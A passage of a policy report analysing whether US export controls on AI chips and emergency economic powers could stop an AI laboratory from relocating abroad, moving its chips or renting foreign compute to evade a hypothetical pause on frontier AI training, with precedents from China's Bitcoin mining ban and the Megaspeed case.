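|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo | Required, and BIS normally refuses |
| About 40 countries, including China and most of the Middle East | Anywhere | Required |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Outside the US | Required, decided case by case |
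| The same five countries | United States | Not required, but the seller reports each month |
| Everywhere else, including France and Japan | Any country without a US arms embargo | Not required, unless the data center serves companies from embargoed countries on a large scale |

The count of about 40 countries comes from Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the five additions bring it to about 45. Terms vary within that group. For instance, BIS now applies a presumption of approval to the United Arab Emirates. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists two dozen embargoed countries besides Macau, including Russia, Iran and Venezuela.

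The headquarters test dates from November 2023. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS guidance of May 2026 confirmed that the test also applies to subsidiaries in third countries. A Chinese company therefore can't escape the rule by buying through an office in Paris. The test considers the company and its ultimate parent, not the founders' citizenship or former employers, so a company that former OpenAI staff set up and run in Paris counts as a French buyer.

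### The worldwide licence that nobody enforced

For a few months in 2025, the French order looked set to need authorisation. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published that January, would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes tiers, with 18 favoured countries at the top and limits on how many chips many of the others could receive. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models.

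Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month, after industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, together with the control on model weights.

Even this rule would probably have let the French laboratory buy the chips. France and Japan were both in the top tier, and companies based there could have used a standing exception instead of applying for a licence for each shipment. But a government that wanted to stop them would only have had to withdraw the exception, whereas now it would have to create the licence requirement first.

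According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the part of the Diffusion Rule that extended the foreign direct product rule for AI chips to every destination in the world. So American law still covers a server shipped from Taiwan to France, although it imposes no requirements on most buyers there.

### The rule of November 2026

The rule that replaced it deals instead with renting chips. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent them, and data centers in Southeast Asia grew to serve them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying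 computing capacity was not an export.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires suppliers to get a licence for foreign data centers with heavy Chinese use. The requirement applies when the supplier knows that companies from embargoed countries get, or will get, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power there.

BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group, so 758 H100s are enough to pass 12 million, according to National Law Review. Five of Nvidia's GB200 racks would also pass it.

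This is a tiny amount for frontier training. The 160,000 H100s in the Grok 4 example have a total of about 2.5 billion TPP. A group of 758 H100s has less than half of one percent of that and would need about 52 years to finish the run. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and says the Diffusion Rule would have let a company export more than twice as much without a licence. If BIS applied a similar threshold to a relocated laboratory, the laboratory could not do frontier work while staying below it.

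The rule also blocks several ways round the threshold. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists the main ones:

- Data centers that pool their computing power over a network count as one, so an operator can't split a Chinese customer's work among small sites.
- The control also applies when the data center's customer is, say, Singaporean but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.
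- If a data center takes on such work after its chips have arrived, the change itself counts as an in-country transfer and needs a licence.
- A supplier has to find out whom the data center serves. If the data center will not say, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, are exempt. Data centers that already serve companies from embargoed countries above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If BIS refuses many of those licences, chips that Chinese companies now rent in Southeast Asia could become available to other customers early next year.

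BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already required a licence whenever such a company used more than half of a data center's computing power, and it asks firms that thought otherwise to report themselves. Morrison Foerster thinks BIS's claims about past deployments are open to challenge.

The rule also requires a licence for chip exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, from which BIS thinks chips are especially likely to reach China. A factory now also needs a licence to hand over certain advanced chips if BIS has neither approved nor authorised their designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers in Taiwan and many allied countries can qualify as authorised, but Israeli designers can't. A laboratory in France that wanted its own chip could in principle qualify, but designing a chip and bringing it into production takes years.

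### A laboratory in France or Japan

The French laboratory appears to need no licence today. According to BIS's summary of the rule, the data center control applies only to companies with headquarters in embargoed countries or Macau, and neither France nor Japan is among the five countries with the new licence requirement. Katten reads the rule the same way, and says that projects outside the listed countries, such as those in Europe, may go on buying American hardware for ordinary customers. By the same reasoning, a laboratory in Japan could buy it too.

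The laboratory would have to be careful about its customers, though. If it provided its models to a Chinese company, the data center that ran its chips might count as working for that company, and the chip supplier would then need a licence. A Chinese parent company would bring the laboratory under the stricter headquarters test. The supplier can't safely ship the chips until it knows who owns the laboratory and whom it serves. A team with French or Japanese investors and no Chinese business would not have these problems. Money from Abu Dhabi would not trigger the control either, because the UAE is not on the embargo list.

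As of December 2026, American export law does not block the purchase, but a lack of money, competition from other customers or a shortage of electricity could still delay it.

### The same laboratory in Malaysia

In Malaysia, the laboratory would need a licence for its first shipment of chips. BIS decides case by case and considers American security and foreign policy, the quality of Malaysia's own export controls, and how well Malaysia cooperates on enforcement. If the American government had just halted frontier training at home as a danger to the country, it could refuse the licence on security grounds without writing a new rule. The laboratory would also need a licence to buy second-hand chips in Malaysia, because the requirement covers transfers within the country. In France, a company with spare chips could sell them to the laboratory without asking BIS.

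The exception for American companies would work badly in a pause. BIS wrote it assuming that a buyer headquartered in the United States is unlikely to pass chips to China, but in a pause, American companies are the ones the government is trying to stop. A Malaysian subsidiary of a halted company could receive chips without a licence, and its supplier would only have to report the shipment. The pause law might still apply to the subsidiary through its parent. An American cloud company could also bring chips into Malaysia under the exception and rent them to the new laboratory.

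### What Washington would have to add

The quickest general measure would be to add France and Japan to the list of five. The Secretary of Commerce may designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). But BIS justifies the existing list by the risk that chips will be diverted, and it would be awkward to stop a laboratory in Tokyo by accusing Japan of posing that risk. The designation would also affect every Japanese company that buys AI chips, and the founders could move to a country not yet listed.

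If chip exports to every country required a licence, laboratories could not escape the controls by moving again. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could revive the Diffusion Rule's basic design without its exceptions for allies, then refuse chips for frontier training while approving most other orders. It would have to process a great many harmless applications to catch a few for frontier training.

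An entry on the Entity List would be much narrower. A committee of officials from several departments can add a foreign company by majority vote if it finds that the company threatens American security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers would then need a licence to sell to that laboratory. The founders could set up another company under a new name, or rent chips from a data center company.

BIS could also attach a condition to how the chips are used, which seems to me an imperfect barrier but one that would take little effort to impose.

 

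The November rule already contains most of the provisions needed. BIS would replace "computing power for a Chinese company" with "a training run above a given size" and could leave the rest mostly unchanged. Suppliers would question the data center's operator before shipping, and a later switch to forbidden training would count as a transfer that needs a licence. In principle, these requirements would cover chips already in France as well as new orders.

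There are precedents for such conditions. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company could get a general authorisation to build data centers abroad. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, the holder could place no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside a favoured group, and American holders had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A separate condition restricted "advanced AI training" without authorisation. BIS removed the programme in November 2026, before it had been seriously tested. Under a rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026), shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of its American sales, the recipient must screen remote users, and an independent laboratory must check every shipment.

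A condition on training would be harder to enforce than one on customers, because a chip supplier can look up who owns a company but can't see what the company computes. The data center operator would almost certainly notice a frontier training run, but an operator that also owns the laboratory would have a strong reason not to report it. Sastry and colleagues discuss building the limits into the hardware, for example by restricting the links between chips so that nobody can join too many of them into one cluster, or by requiring several parties to approve a large run. These ideas are exploratory and would not affect the millions of chips already installed.

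The law is uncertain too. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear authority to regulate what a foreign data center does with its computing power, partly because BIS supported a bill to grant that authority and Congress has not passed it. A condition on training would be open to the same challenge. Congress could resolve this in the law that imposed the pause.

### How fast it could act

BIS takes weeks to issue a rule once the president has decided on it. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2026, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The November 2026 rule took effect within days of its release, and BIS is collecting comments while it is in force.

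BIS can act faster still by sending a letter telling a particular company that it needs a licence for particular goods. In August 2022, such a letter immediately stopped Nvidia's sales of its best chips to China. The November rule adds a new power to send these letters, but National Law Review describes that power as covering chips that might end up serving companies from embargoed countries. BIS would need a different legal basis for a letter about a French laboratory with no Chinese customers.

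An order for 64,000 GB200s would take far longer to fill than any of these measures would take to adopt, and US officials would probably hear of it early. The greater risk is that the laboratory buys its chips before the pause. Founders who saw a pause coming could take delivery while no licence was needed, and BIS could then control the chips only through a condition on their use or by threatening to cut off future supplies. The slowest step in adopting a measure is likely to be the decision to do so. According to BIS's press release (2026), the November rule was written at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule.

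### What it would cost

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, opposed worldwide licensing in its comments on the Diffusion Rule. SIA (2025) argued that the rule would burden a vast range of ordinary computing products, including older and weaker chips, regardless of the buyer's purpose and even for small clusters. It warned that this could undermine American leadership. SIA's members have a financial interest in the matter because they lose sales when BIS delays or refuses licences, but allied governments also objected.

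A pause would probably strengthen the industry's resistance. American laboratories buy a large part of the world's AI chips, and if they stopped expanding, Nvidia would want foreign customers more than it does now. Washington would be asking chip companies to give up some sales abroad just as their sales at home were falling.

In the longer term, other countries would try to build a chip supply without American technology, but they would need to replace the chip designs, the design software and many of the machines in the factories. China has the strongest motive and has gone furthest, but a French laboratory could not safely rely on Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere "risks violating" American export rules, Mondaq reports. Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together have much of the necessary skill, but replacing the American technology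 would still take many years and a great deal of money.

A pause of a year or two would end before such an effort produced competitive chips. But if the effort succeeded later, the United States would permanently lose its control over foreign chip sales, including sales to China. Allies would be more likely to start one if they thought Washington might cut them off again. The November rule already threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls.

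The cost depends heavily on how many buyers a measure affects. SIA's complaint about controls that ignore purpose and cluster size would be much weaker against a licence that applied only to very large training runs. Few companies outside the United States and China have enough chips in one place for such a run, and a French bank or hospital could keep buying chips as before.

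## Could an existing company leave with its chips?

A new laboratory would have to order its chips and wait for them, but OpenAI and Anthropic each already use the equivalent of more than a million H100s. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the US government could easily stop such a company from moving its operation abroad, and probably would. A company trying to escape American control altogether, the case the essay considers, would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, since the government could still reach it through any American cloud provider it kept using.

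The argument runs as follows:

- Shipping chips out of the country counts as an export even if nobody buys them, so export controls apply.
- The president can tighten those controls without asking Congress.
- He can also freeze assets and block transactions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law.
- Nobody could move millions of chips without the government noticing.
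- A company that abandoned its American assets would lose its chips, banks, investors and future chip supply, and with them its competitive position.

### Shipping the chips

A shipment to the company's own site abroad is an export, but many exports need no licence. Under the rules of December 2026, a company could apparently send its chips to France or Japan without one, so BIS would have to impose a new requirement before it could stop the shipment.

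The June 2026 ban on two Anthropic models shows how quickly the US government can act. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from the models, including those inside the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic disagreed with the order but immediately began switching off both models for all customers.

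No export control had applied to the two models before, so the government did not need an existing rule to act. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the likely legal basis is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department send its letters to individual companies when an activity may involve weapons of mass destruction. The government did not publish the order or its legal basis at the time, so it is hard to know whether the same power would cover chips bound for an ally.

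OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. For either company to leave with those chips, Amazon, Google or Microsoft would have to pull its own hardware out of working data centers and fly it abroad for one customer, and none of them has much reason to do that. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI own many chips, but they have reasons to stay. Google and Meta earn a great deal of money in the United States, and Elon Musk's rocket business depends partly on government contracts.

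Weight would not be much of an obstacle. A rack of 72 GB200s weighs roughly 1.4 tonnes, so the 64,000 chips needed to repeat the Grok 4 run in 90 days would weigh about 1,200 tonnes in their racks, which a dozen large cargo planes could carry.

### Freezing the money

The president can use IEEPA only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). An American company that wants to leave is not obviously a foreign threat, so the government would probably argue that the threat is what other states could do with frontier AI outside American control. Redwood Research expects this argument to be enough, because past readings of the condition have been broad. The law also applies only to property in which a foreign country or foreign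 national has an interest. Most moves would meet that test, since the company would need a foreign landlord, bank and electricity supplier.

In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The Court reasoned that tariffs raise revenue, whereas the powers named in the law are ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", for example by prohibiting transactions. Stopping a company from moving its assets abroad fits that description fairly well, so the ruling supports Redwood Research's argument more than it weakens it.

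A frozen company could still cite part of the ruling in its favor. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for measures of great economic or political importance. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for those three, refused to exempt emergency laws from the doctrine. But the company would have a harder case than the importers had, because presidents had regularly used IEEPA for sanctions, while none had used it for tariffs before 2025.

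Even a company with a good case might win too late. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but suspended their rulings during the appeal, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The worldwide tariffs therefore stayed in place for more than ten months after President Trump announced them. A freeze of that length could ruin a company that spends billions on compute every quarter, although a court might act sooner if the company could not pay its staff.

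It is least clear whether the law would stop a company from taking its model weights. Redwood Research calls it illegal to move a company's intellectual property abroad, but a reader commenting on *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* at the forum LessWrong doubted that any export restriction covers weights. That doubt is stronger now that BIS has dropped the Diffusion Rule's control on them. IEEPA might not restrict them either, because Congress has exempted "informational materials" such as films and compact disks, and a company could argue that weights are information too. But according to the encyclopedia entry *International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977)*, the exemption does not cover exports controlled on national security or foreign policy grounds, so a new BIS control on weights would probably defeat that argument.

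### Leaving unnoticed

Redwood Research points out that smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier company would have to move millions. This comparison slightly overstates how easily a government could stop the move, because small batches add up, as the smuggling of chips into China shows. A team that wanted only to rebuild a year-old model could also do so with 20,000 to 60,000 GB200s.

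A frontier company would find it harder to move chips secretly than smugglers do, because smugglers buy through middlemen in several countries, while the company's chips sit in a few well-known buildings. The company would also need help from data center owners, shippers and banks, who would all be breaking the law. Hundreds of employees would have to know about the plan, and at least one of them would very likely talk.

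A secret departure therefore looks close to impossible once the government has forbidden the move. The company's best chance would be to ship the chips openly while no licence was required, either before the pause or in the first days after it began.

### Leaving the assets behind

A desperate company could write off its American property and start again abroad, but Redwood Research thinks the company would then fall behind its competitors. Redwood says Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centers in the United States, though it has no good estimate of where each company's compute is. Nvidia could not supply a company under American sanctions, and no bank that wanted to do business in the United States could serve it, so even paying salaries would be difficult. One reader thought the need for investors would have been enough to make the essay's case, citing Crunchbase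 figures of $340 billion in American venture capital in 2025 and $58 billion in Europe.

A pause changes this calculation, because the essay compares the departing company with American rivals that stay and keep working, and in a pause those rivals would have stopped. A company that arrived abroad with a tenth of its former computing power would be far weaker than before, but perhaps not much weaker than anyone else still allowed to train.

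The halted company could also lose a lot of revenue by leaving, since a pause on development need not stop it from selling its existing models. If companies expected the pause to last a year, most would probably wait.

None of these measures would stop individuals from leaving with what they know. Redwood Research's author agrees in the LessWrong discussion that American staff can probably join foreign companies. Researchers have already left Meta and Google DeepMind to found the French company Mistral. But the author argues that departing staff could not bring the intellectual property, money or chips that a foreign company would need to catch up, and that a mass exodus would provoke a stronger reaction than the few departures happening now. The essay gives no evidence of how much the researchers' knowledge is worth without those resources.

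### Would the government want to stop the move?

The essay's evidence of political will mostly concerns the American lead in AI. It cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which treated AI dominance as a matter of national security, and the government's purchase of a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. It also compares an AI company's departure to the weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin moving to Canada. A government that had just ordered a pause would already have put that lead at risk, so the essay's reasons might not apply to it.

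A president who ordered the pause himself because he feared AI would escape human control would have a stronger motive to stop the company from leaving than any in the essay. If the work moved abroad, the danger would remain and he would have less power over it.

If Congress imposed a pause over a veto, the president would still hold the export and emergency powers but would dislike the policy they were meant to protect. He might use them anyway, because a president who believes the United States must win the AI race would not want a company like Anthropic to move to Abu Dhabi. But he might also tolerate foreign subsidiaries that continued the work under American ownership. Congress could limit his discretion by writing the restrictions on chips and weights into the pause law, so that they applied without an emergency declaration.

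One reader on LessWrong doubted that the US government would have the political will to stop a company from leaving, even without a pause, since the same administration lets Nvidia sell chips to China. The author considers this fair but weak evidence. Chip sales earn money for American companies, and the government can stop them later, whereas it would struggle to bring back a company that had left.

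### Building abroad a little at a time

A frontier company would draw less attention by opening another data center in Norway than by announcing its departure. Redwood Research expects even a gradual shift to cause a backlash, and mentions the Diffusion Rule's limit on how much computing power companies could place abroad. But the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced that rule, and in 2025 it promised instead to share American AI technology with trusted foreign countries. The November 2026 rule exempts American companies from its new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, as Morrison Foerster notes.

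A company could probably put much of its new capacity abroad over several years without breaking any rule or causing much alarm. It would still be an American company, so Washington could still give orders to the parent and prosecute its executives. To become independent, it would also have to move its headquarters, ownership and bank accounts, which the government would certainly notice. But American officials would need the host country's help to seize the chips already abroad.

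### What happened when China banned Bitcoin mining

China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for owners moving computing hardware abroad to escape a government. Bitcoin miners use specialised machines to race to guess a number, and each winner earns new coins. Analysts measure the network's capacity in guesses per second, counted in exahashes (one exahash is a billion billion guesses).

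Bitcoin mining had begun to leave China before the ban. China's share of the world's capacity peaked at 75.5% in September 2019, according to Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance data presented in *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). By April 2021 it had dropped to 46%, ForkLog reports from the same data. The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* links this decline to the growing role of large investors in North America.

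The world's Bitcoin mining capacity fell by 38% in June 2021, the month of China's ban. It reached a low of 57 exahashes a second on 27 June. By 21 December, about six months later, it had climbed to 194, which the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) describes as almost a full recovery. In February 2022 it set a record of 248.

| Share of world capacity | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
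|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | about 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

The United States gained the most capacity, going from 43 exahashes a second in August to 71 in January, but the data do not show how much of the increase came from machines shipped from China and how much from newly bought ones. World capacity rebounded by 20% during July and August, which Rauchs took as a sign that some Chinese machines were already running abroad.

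Kazakhstan took in many miners quickly and then could not supply them all with electricity. Repeated power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced them to suspend work, and the government raised taxes on mining and pursued unregistered miners. Russia had plenty of energy and a border with China, but its mining capacity fell by about a third between August and January. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that political risk deterred miners, because Russia's central bank wanted to outlaw mining.

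Much mining also continued inside China. China's reported share of mining was zero in July and August, then 22% in September. The Centre doubts that miners could have built so many hidden sites in a month. It infers miners' locations from the IP addresses that mining pools record, which miners can disguise. Many Chinese miners had probably never stopped, and had made their machines appear to be abroad until they felt safer. They worked at small, scattered sites, often using off-grid electricity.

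The figures for August therefore overstate how much had left, and some of the gains elsewhere may have been machines still running in China but reported as being in other countries. By January 2022 China's reported share was a little under half of what it had been in April 2021. Total world capacity was close to its old level by then, so the ban seems to have removed roughly half of China's mining while barely reducing the world total.

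### Why AI clusters are harder to move

Each Bitcoin machine works independently and needs electricity, fans and a modest internet connection, so ten thousand of them can earn as much in a hundred sheds as in one building. The chips in a frontier training run usually exchange results constantly, so they have to sit close together on a very fast network that takes skilled people months to install and test.

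They also need far more power and cooling in one place. At the power per chip implied by the 130 megawatts in the Grok 4 example, a rack of 72 GB200s draws about 145 kilowatts, and it needs liquid cooling that an ordinary warehouse doesn't have. A host that could find a few megawatts for a group of miners might need years to supply a 130-megawatt site. Kazakhstan's grid could not cope with the miners, even though they could spread across the country.

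Air freight costs little compared with a $30,000 AI chip, so an owner could easily afford to fly a cluster abroad. But leaving the chips idle while waiting for a building would be expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, the owner of 160,000 H100s would forgo about $7.7 million a day, or $1.4 billion over the six months Bitcoin mining took to recover.

Frontier AI training would also be harder to hide than cryptocurrency mining. China's remaining miners escaped notice by staying small, and AI researchers could perhaps do the same with small experiments. But a cluster of H100s built for the Grok 4 run would use more than a third as much electricity as San Diego.

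The Chinese government also seems to have made little effort to keep the machines. It wanted the mining to stop, and miners who shipped their equipment abroad were complying with the ban. An American government that feared frontier AI would also want to keep the chips from leaving, and it already has export controls it could use. The miners also had an obvious destination in the United States, which offered cheap electricity, available sites and several friendly state governments. Under an American pause, AI companies would have to find all of that in another country.

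## Could the work be done on rented foreign computers?

A team that rents chips relies on the provider for the data center and its power. Chinese companies, which can't legally buy the best chips, have rented chips abroad for years. Their experience is the best evidence on whether frontier work can move without moving the chips.

### How a large tenant gets its chips

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle rent out chips in their own data centers. Smaller specialists called neoclouds buy Nvidia chips, often install them in leased space, and sell the computing power. A customer who wants a few chips for an afternoon can sign up online and rent spare ones by the hour. Large customers instead reserve a fixed number of chips for years and pay whether or not they use them. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that Chinese customers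 have reserved much of Southeast Asia's capacity in contracts of five to seven years.

A cloud provider is unlikely to keep 100,000 linked chips idle in case a customer signs up. GMI Cloud, a Californian company that rents out AI chips, planned a site in Taiwan with 7,000 Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200. According to Blocks and Files' *VAST Data storage to star in Taiwan AI Factory* (2025), the site would draw 16 MW and cost $500 million. At the same cost per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would cost about $7 billion. GMI had raised about $93 million in total, less than a fifth of the cost of its Taiwanese site. A provider like that has to borrow most of the money, and lenders usually want a signed customer first. So a customer with a large order negotiates before the provider has bought the chips, and sometimes before the site exists.

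In an Osaka deal in July 2025, the Japanese company Datasection, which had recently moved from marketing into AI data centers, signed a $406 million contract with one large customer and agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 Blackwell chips. The chips arrived in August, according to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, which relays the Financial Times. The contract covers the price of the chips and leaves $134 million for everything else. On the same terms, a tenant would have to commit about $5.2 billion for the 64,000 GB200s that could repeat the Grok 4 run in 90 days. Ninety days' rent would be only about $700 million, but a landlord who had to buy the chips specially would be unlikely to agree to so short a lease.

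Providers rarely publish how much of their capacity is unsold, so the evidence for 2026 is indirect. The rise in rental prices early in the year suggests that clusters were scarce. The biggest buyers had also committed early. OpenAI alone announced agreements for about 26 gigawatts within a few weeks in autumn 2025, according to Zawya's *BlackRock, Nvidia-backed group strikes $40bln AI data center deal*. Datasection claimed that its chips might stand idle for "say, a week" if it lost its main customer. Providers have an incentive to exaggerate demand, but the claim is consistent with the prices. A newcomer wanting a large cluster in 2026 would probably have had to wait.

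### What Chinese companies have rented

Datasection's customer was Tencent, according to the Financial Times' sources, though Datasection has not confirmed it. Tencent rented most of roughly 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka and Sydney through a Tokyo company, in two deals worth about $1.2 billion with terms of three to five years.

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train AI for finance and science. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* reports that the operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer, and puts the deal at up to $100 million for 32 racks. Tan considers 2,300 chips enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. At the speeds assumed in the Grok 4 example, 2,300 chips would need nearly seven years to repeat the Grok 4 training run. Tencent's 15,000 chips are in two countries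 and so do not form a single cluster, but even if they did, they would need a little over a year.

Tan thinks that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and Telepolis names those models as Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao. If so, two of China's best-known model families were trained mainly on chips that their developers did not own and could not lawfully have bought. It is hard to say how much worse the models would have been without the rented chips, since both companies also have chips in China.

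Chinese companies have even rented computers inside the United States. ServerNews' *Безоблачно* mentions 2024 reports that ByteDance was using Oracle's chips there, and in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* the analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance a top customer of both Oracle and Google. Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer third countries because the US government can monitor them more easily in the United States.

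### The dispute over Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a neocloud in Singapore, is the largest reported provider of rented computing power to Chinese customers, and the most controversial. It imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment between 2023 and November 2025, according to customs data cited in Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Megaspeed nhập ít nhất 4,6 tỷ USD thiết bị Nvidia*. That is an estimated 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells. The Blackwells alone would have roughly the computing power of the 160,000 H100s in the Grok 4 example, though they are not all in one place. At the end of 2023, the company had about $6 million in cash.

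Much of the money seems to have come from Megaspeed's customers. Internal documents seen by Reuters record $13.3 billion of contracts in 2024 and 2025, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. Some of the largest were with Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, including a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440. At about $3.4 million each, these look like racks of 72 chips. If the two entries don't overlap, they add up to about 76,000 chips, more than the Grok 4 run would need. But Reuters could not establish how many of the deals went through, according to Vedomosti's *Reuters* (2026). Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary also pledged equipment to Apex as security, according to company records in The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid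 Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). The pledge gave Apex a claim on hardware that Alibaba could not have bought.

Renting to Alibaba was apparently legal at the time. The dispute is over whether Megaspeed also let chips go to China. ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some of Megaspeed's servers went from Malaysia to a company in Shanghai. Megaspeed says it has complied with American export rules, and the documents seen by Reuters do not show any hardware reaching China.

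The matter became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive stepped down for eleven days over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the accusation groundless, and Singapore's prime minister said his authorities had investigated her and found no basis for prosecution, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). On 23 November the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and Apex to its Entity List. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing. Singapore is still investigating whether Megaspeed broke its laws.

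Whatever the investigators conclude, the records suggest that a rich customer can pay a little-known company that rents out computers to assemble chips on nearly the scale of a frontier laboratory. The American response was slow. Officials began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, but the government took another 17 months to blacklist it. The Treasury had wanted to act for months while the Commerce Department delayed, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*. Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that Megaspeed completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the Diffusion Rule was due to apply.

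### A team barred from training at home

A Chinese company that rents computing power in Malaysia can keep its staff in Shanghai. American researchers could not do the same from San Francisco during a pause, because a pause on frontier development would presumably bind anyone who did the work inside the United States, wherever the chips were. They would have to leave the country, but they could settle in Lisbon and train on a cluster in Malaysia, so the country that took them in would not need a large data center of its own.

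Much would depend on who owned the rented computers. If the owner were an American company such as Microsoft, the pause law could forbid American companies to sell computing power for frontier training anywhere in the world. WilmerHale points out that the November rule on Chinese customers already applies to American-run sites abroad, with no exception. The president has also talked of restricting the data centers that American companies run abroad, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), though the firm finds it unclear what policy might follow.

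A Japanese or Malaysian data center operator with no American business has only its chip supply to worry about. Datasection hoped to run more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and its contracts let it drop its customer if American rules on China changed. An operator that wanted no more chips could resist American pressure much longer, perhaps for a full five-year lease, though it might have trouble getting repairs and spare parts.

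Nvidia can also put pressure on companies that rent out its chips. It has told customers that it will not sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia also plans to make neoclouds outside the United States run software that can track where its chips are. Nvidia could also write a ban on unlicensed frontier training into its sales contracts if the government pressed it to.

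A pause would also make owners of foreign data centers less selective about tenants. American laboratories would need fewer foreign chips for training, and the November rule may drive out Chinese tenants as well. With space sitting empty, an owner could no longer count on replacing a tenant within a week, and might risk angering the US government by renting to a relocated team that paid in advance.

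### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), the bill would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled goods and penalise violations, as it already can for shipments. This would settle much of the doubt about whether BIS may regulate what foreign data centers do for their customers. The bill would also cover Chinese customers of data centers inside the United States. Tan explains that BIS has little power over these customers today because selling chips to an American company at home is not an export.

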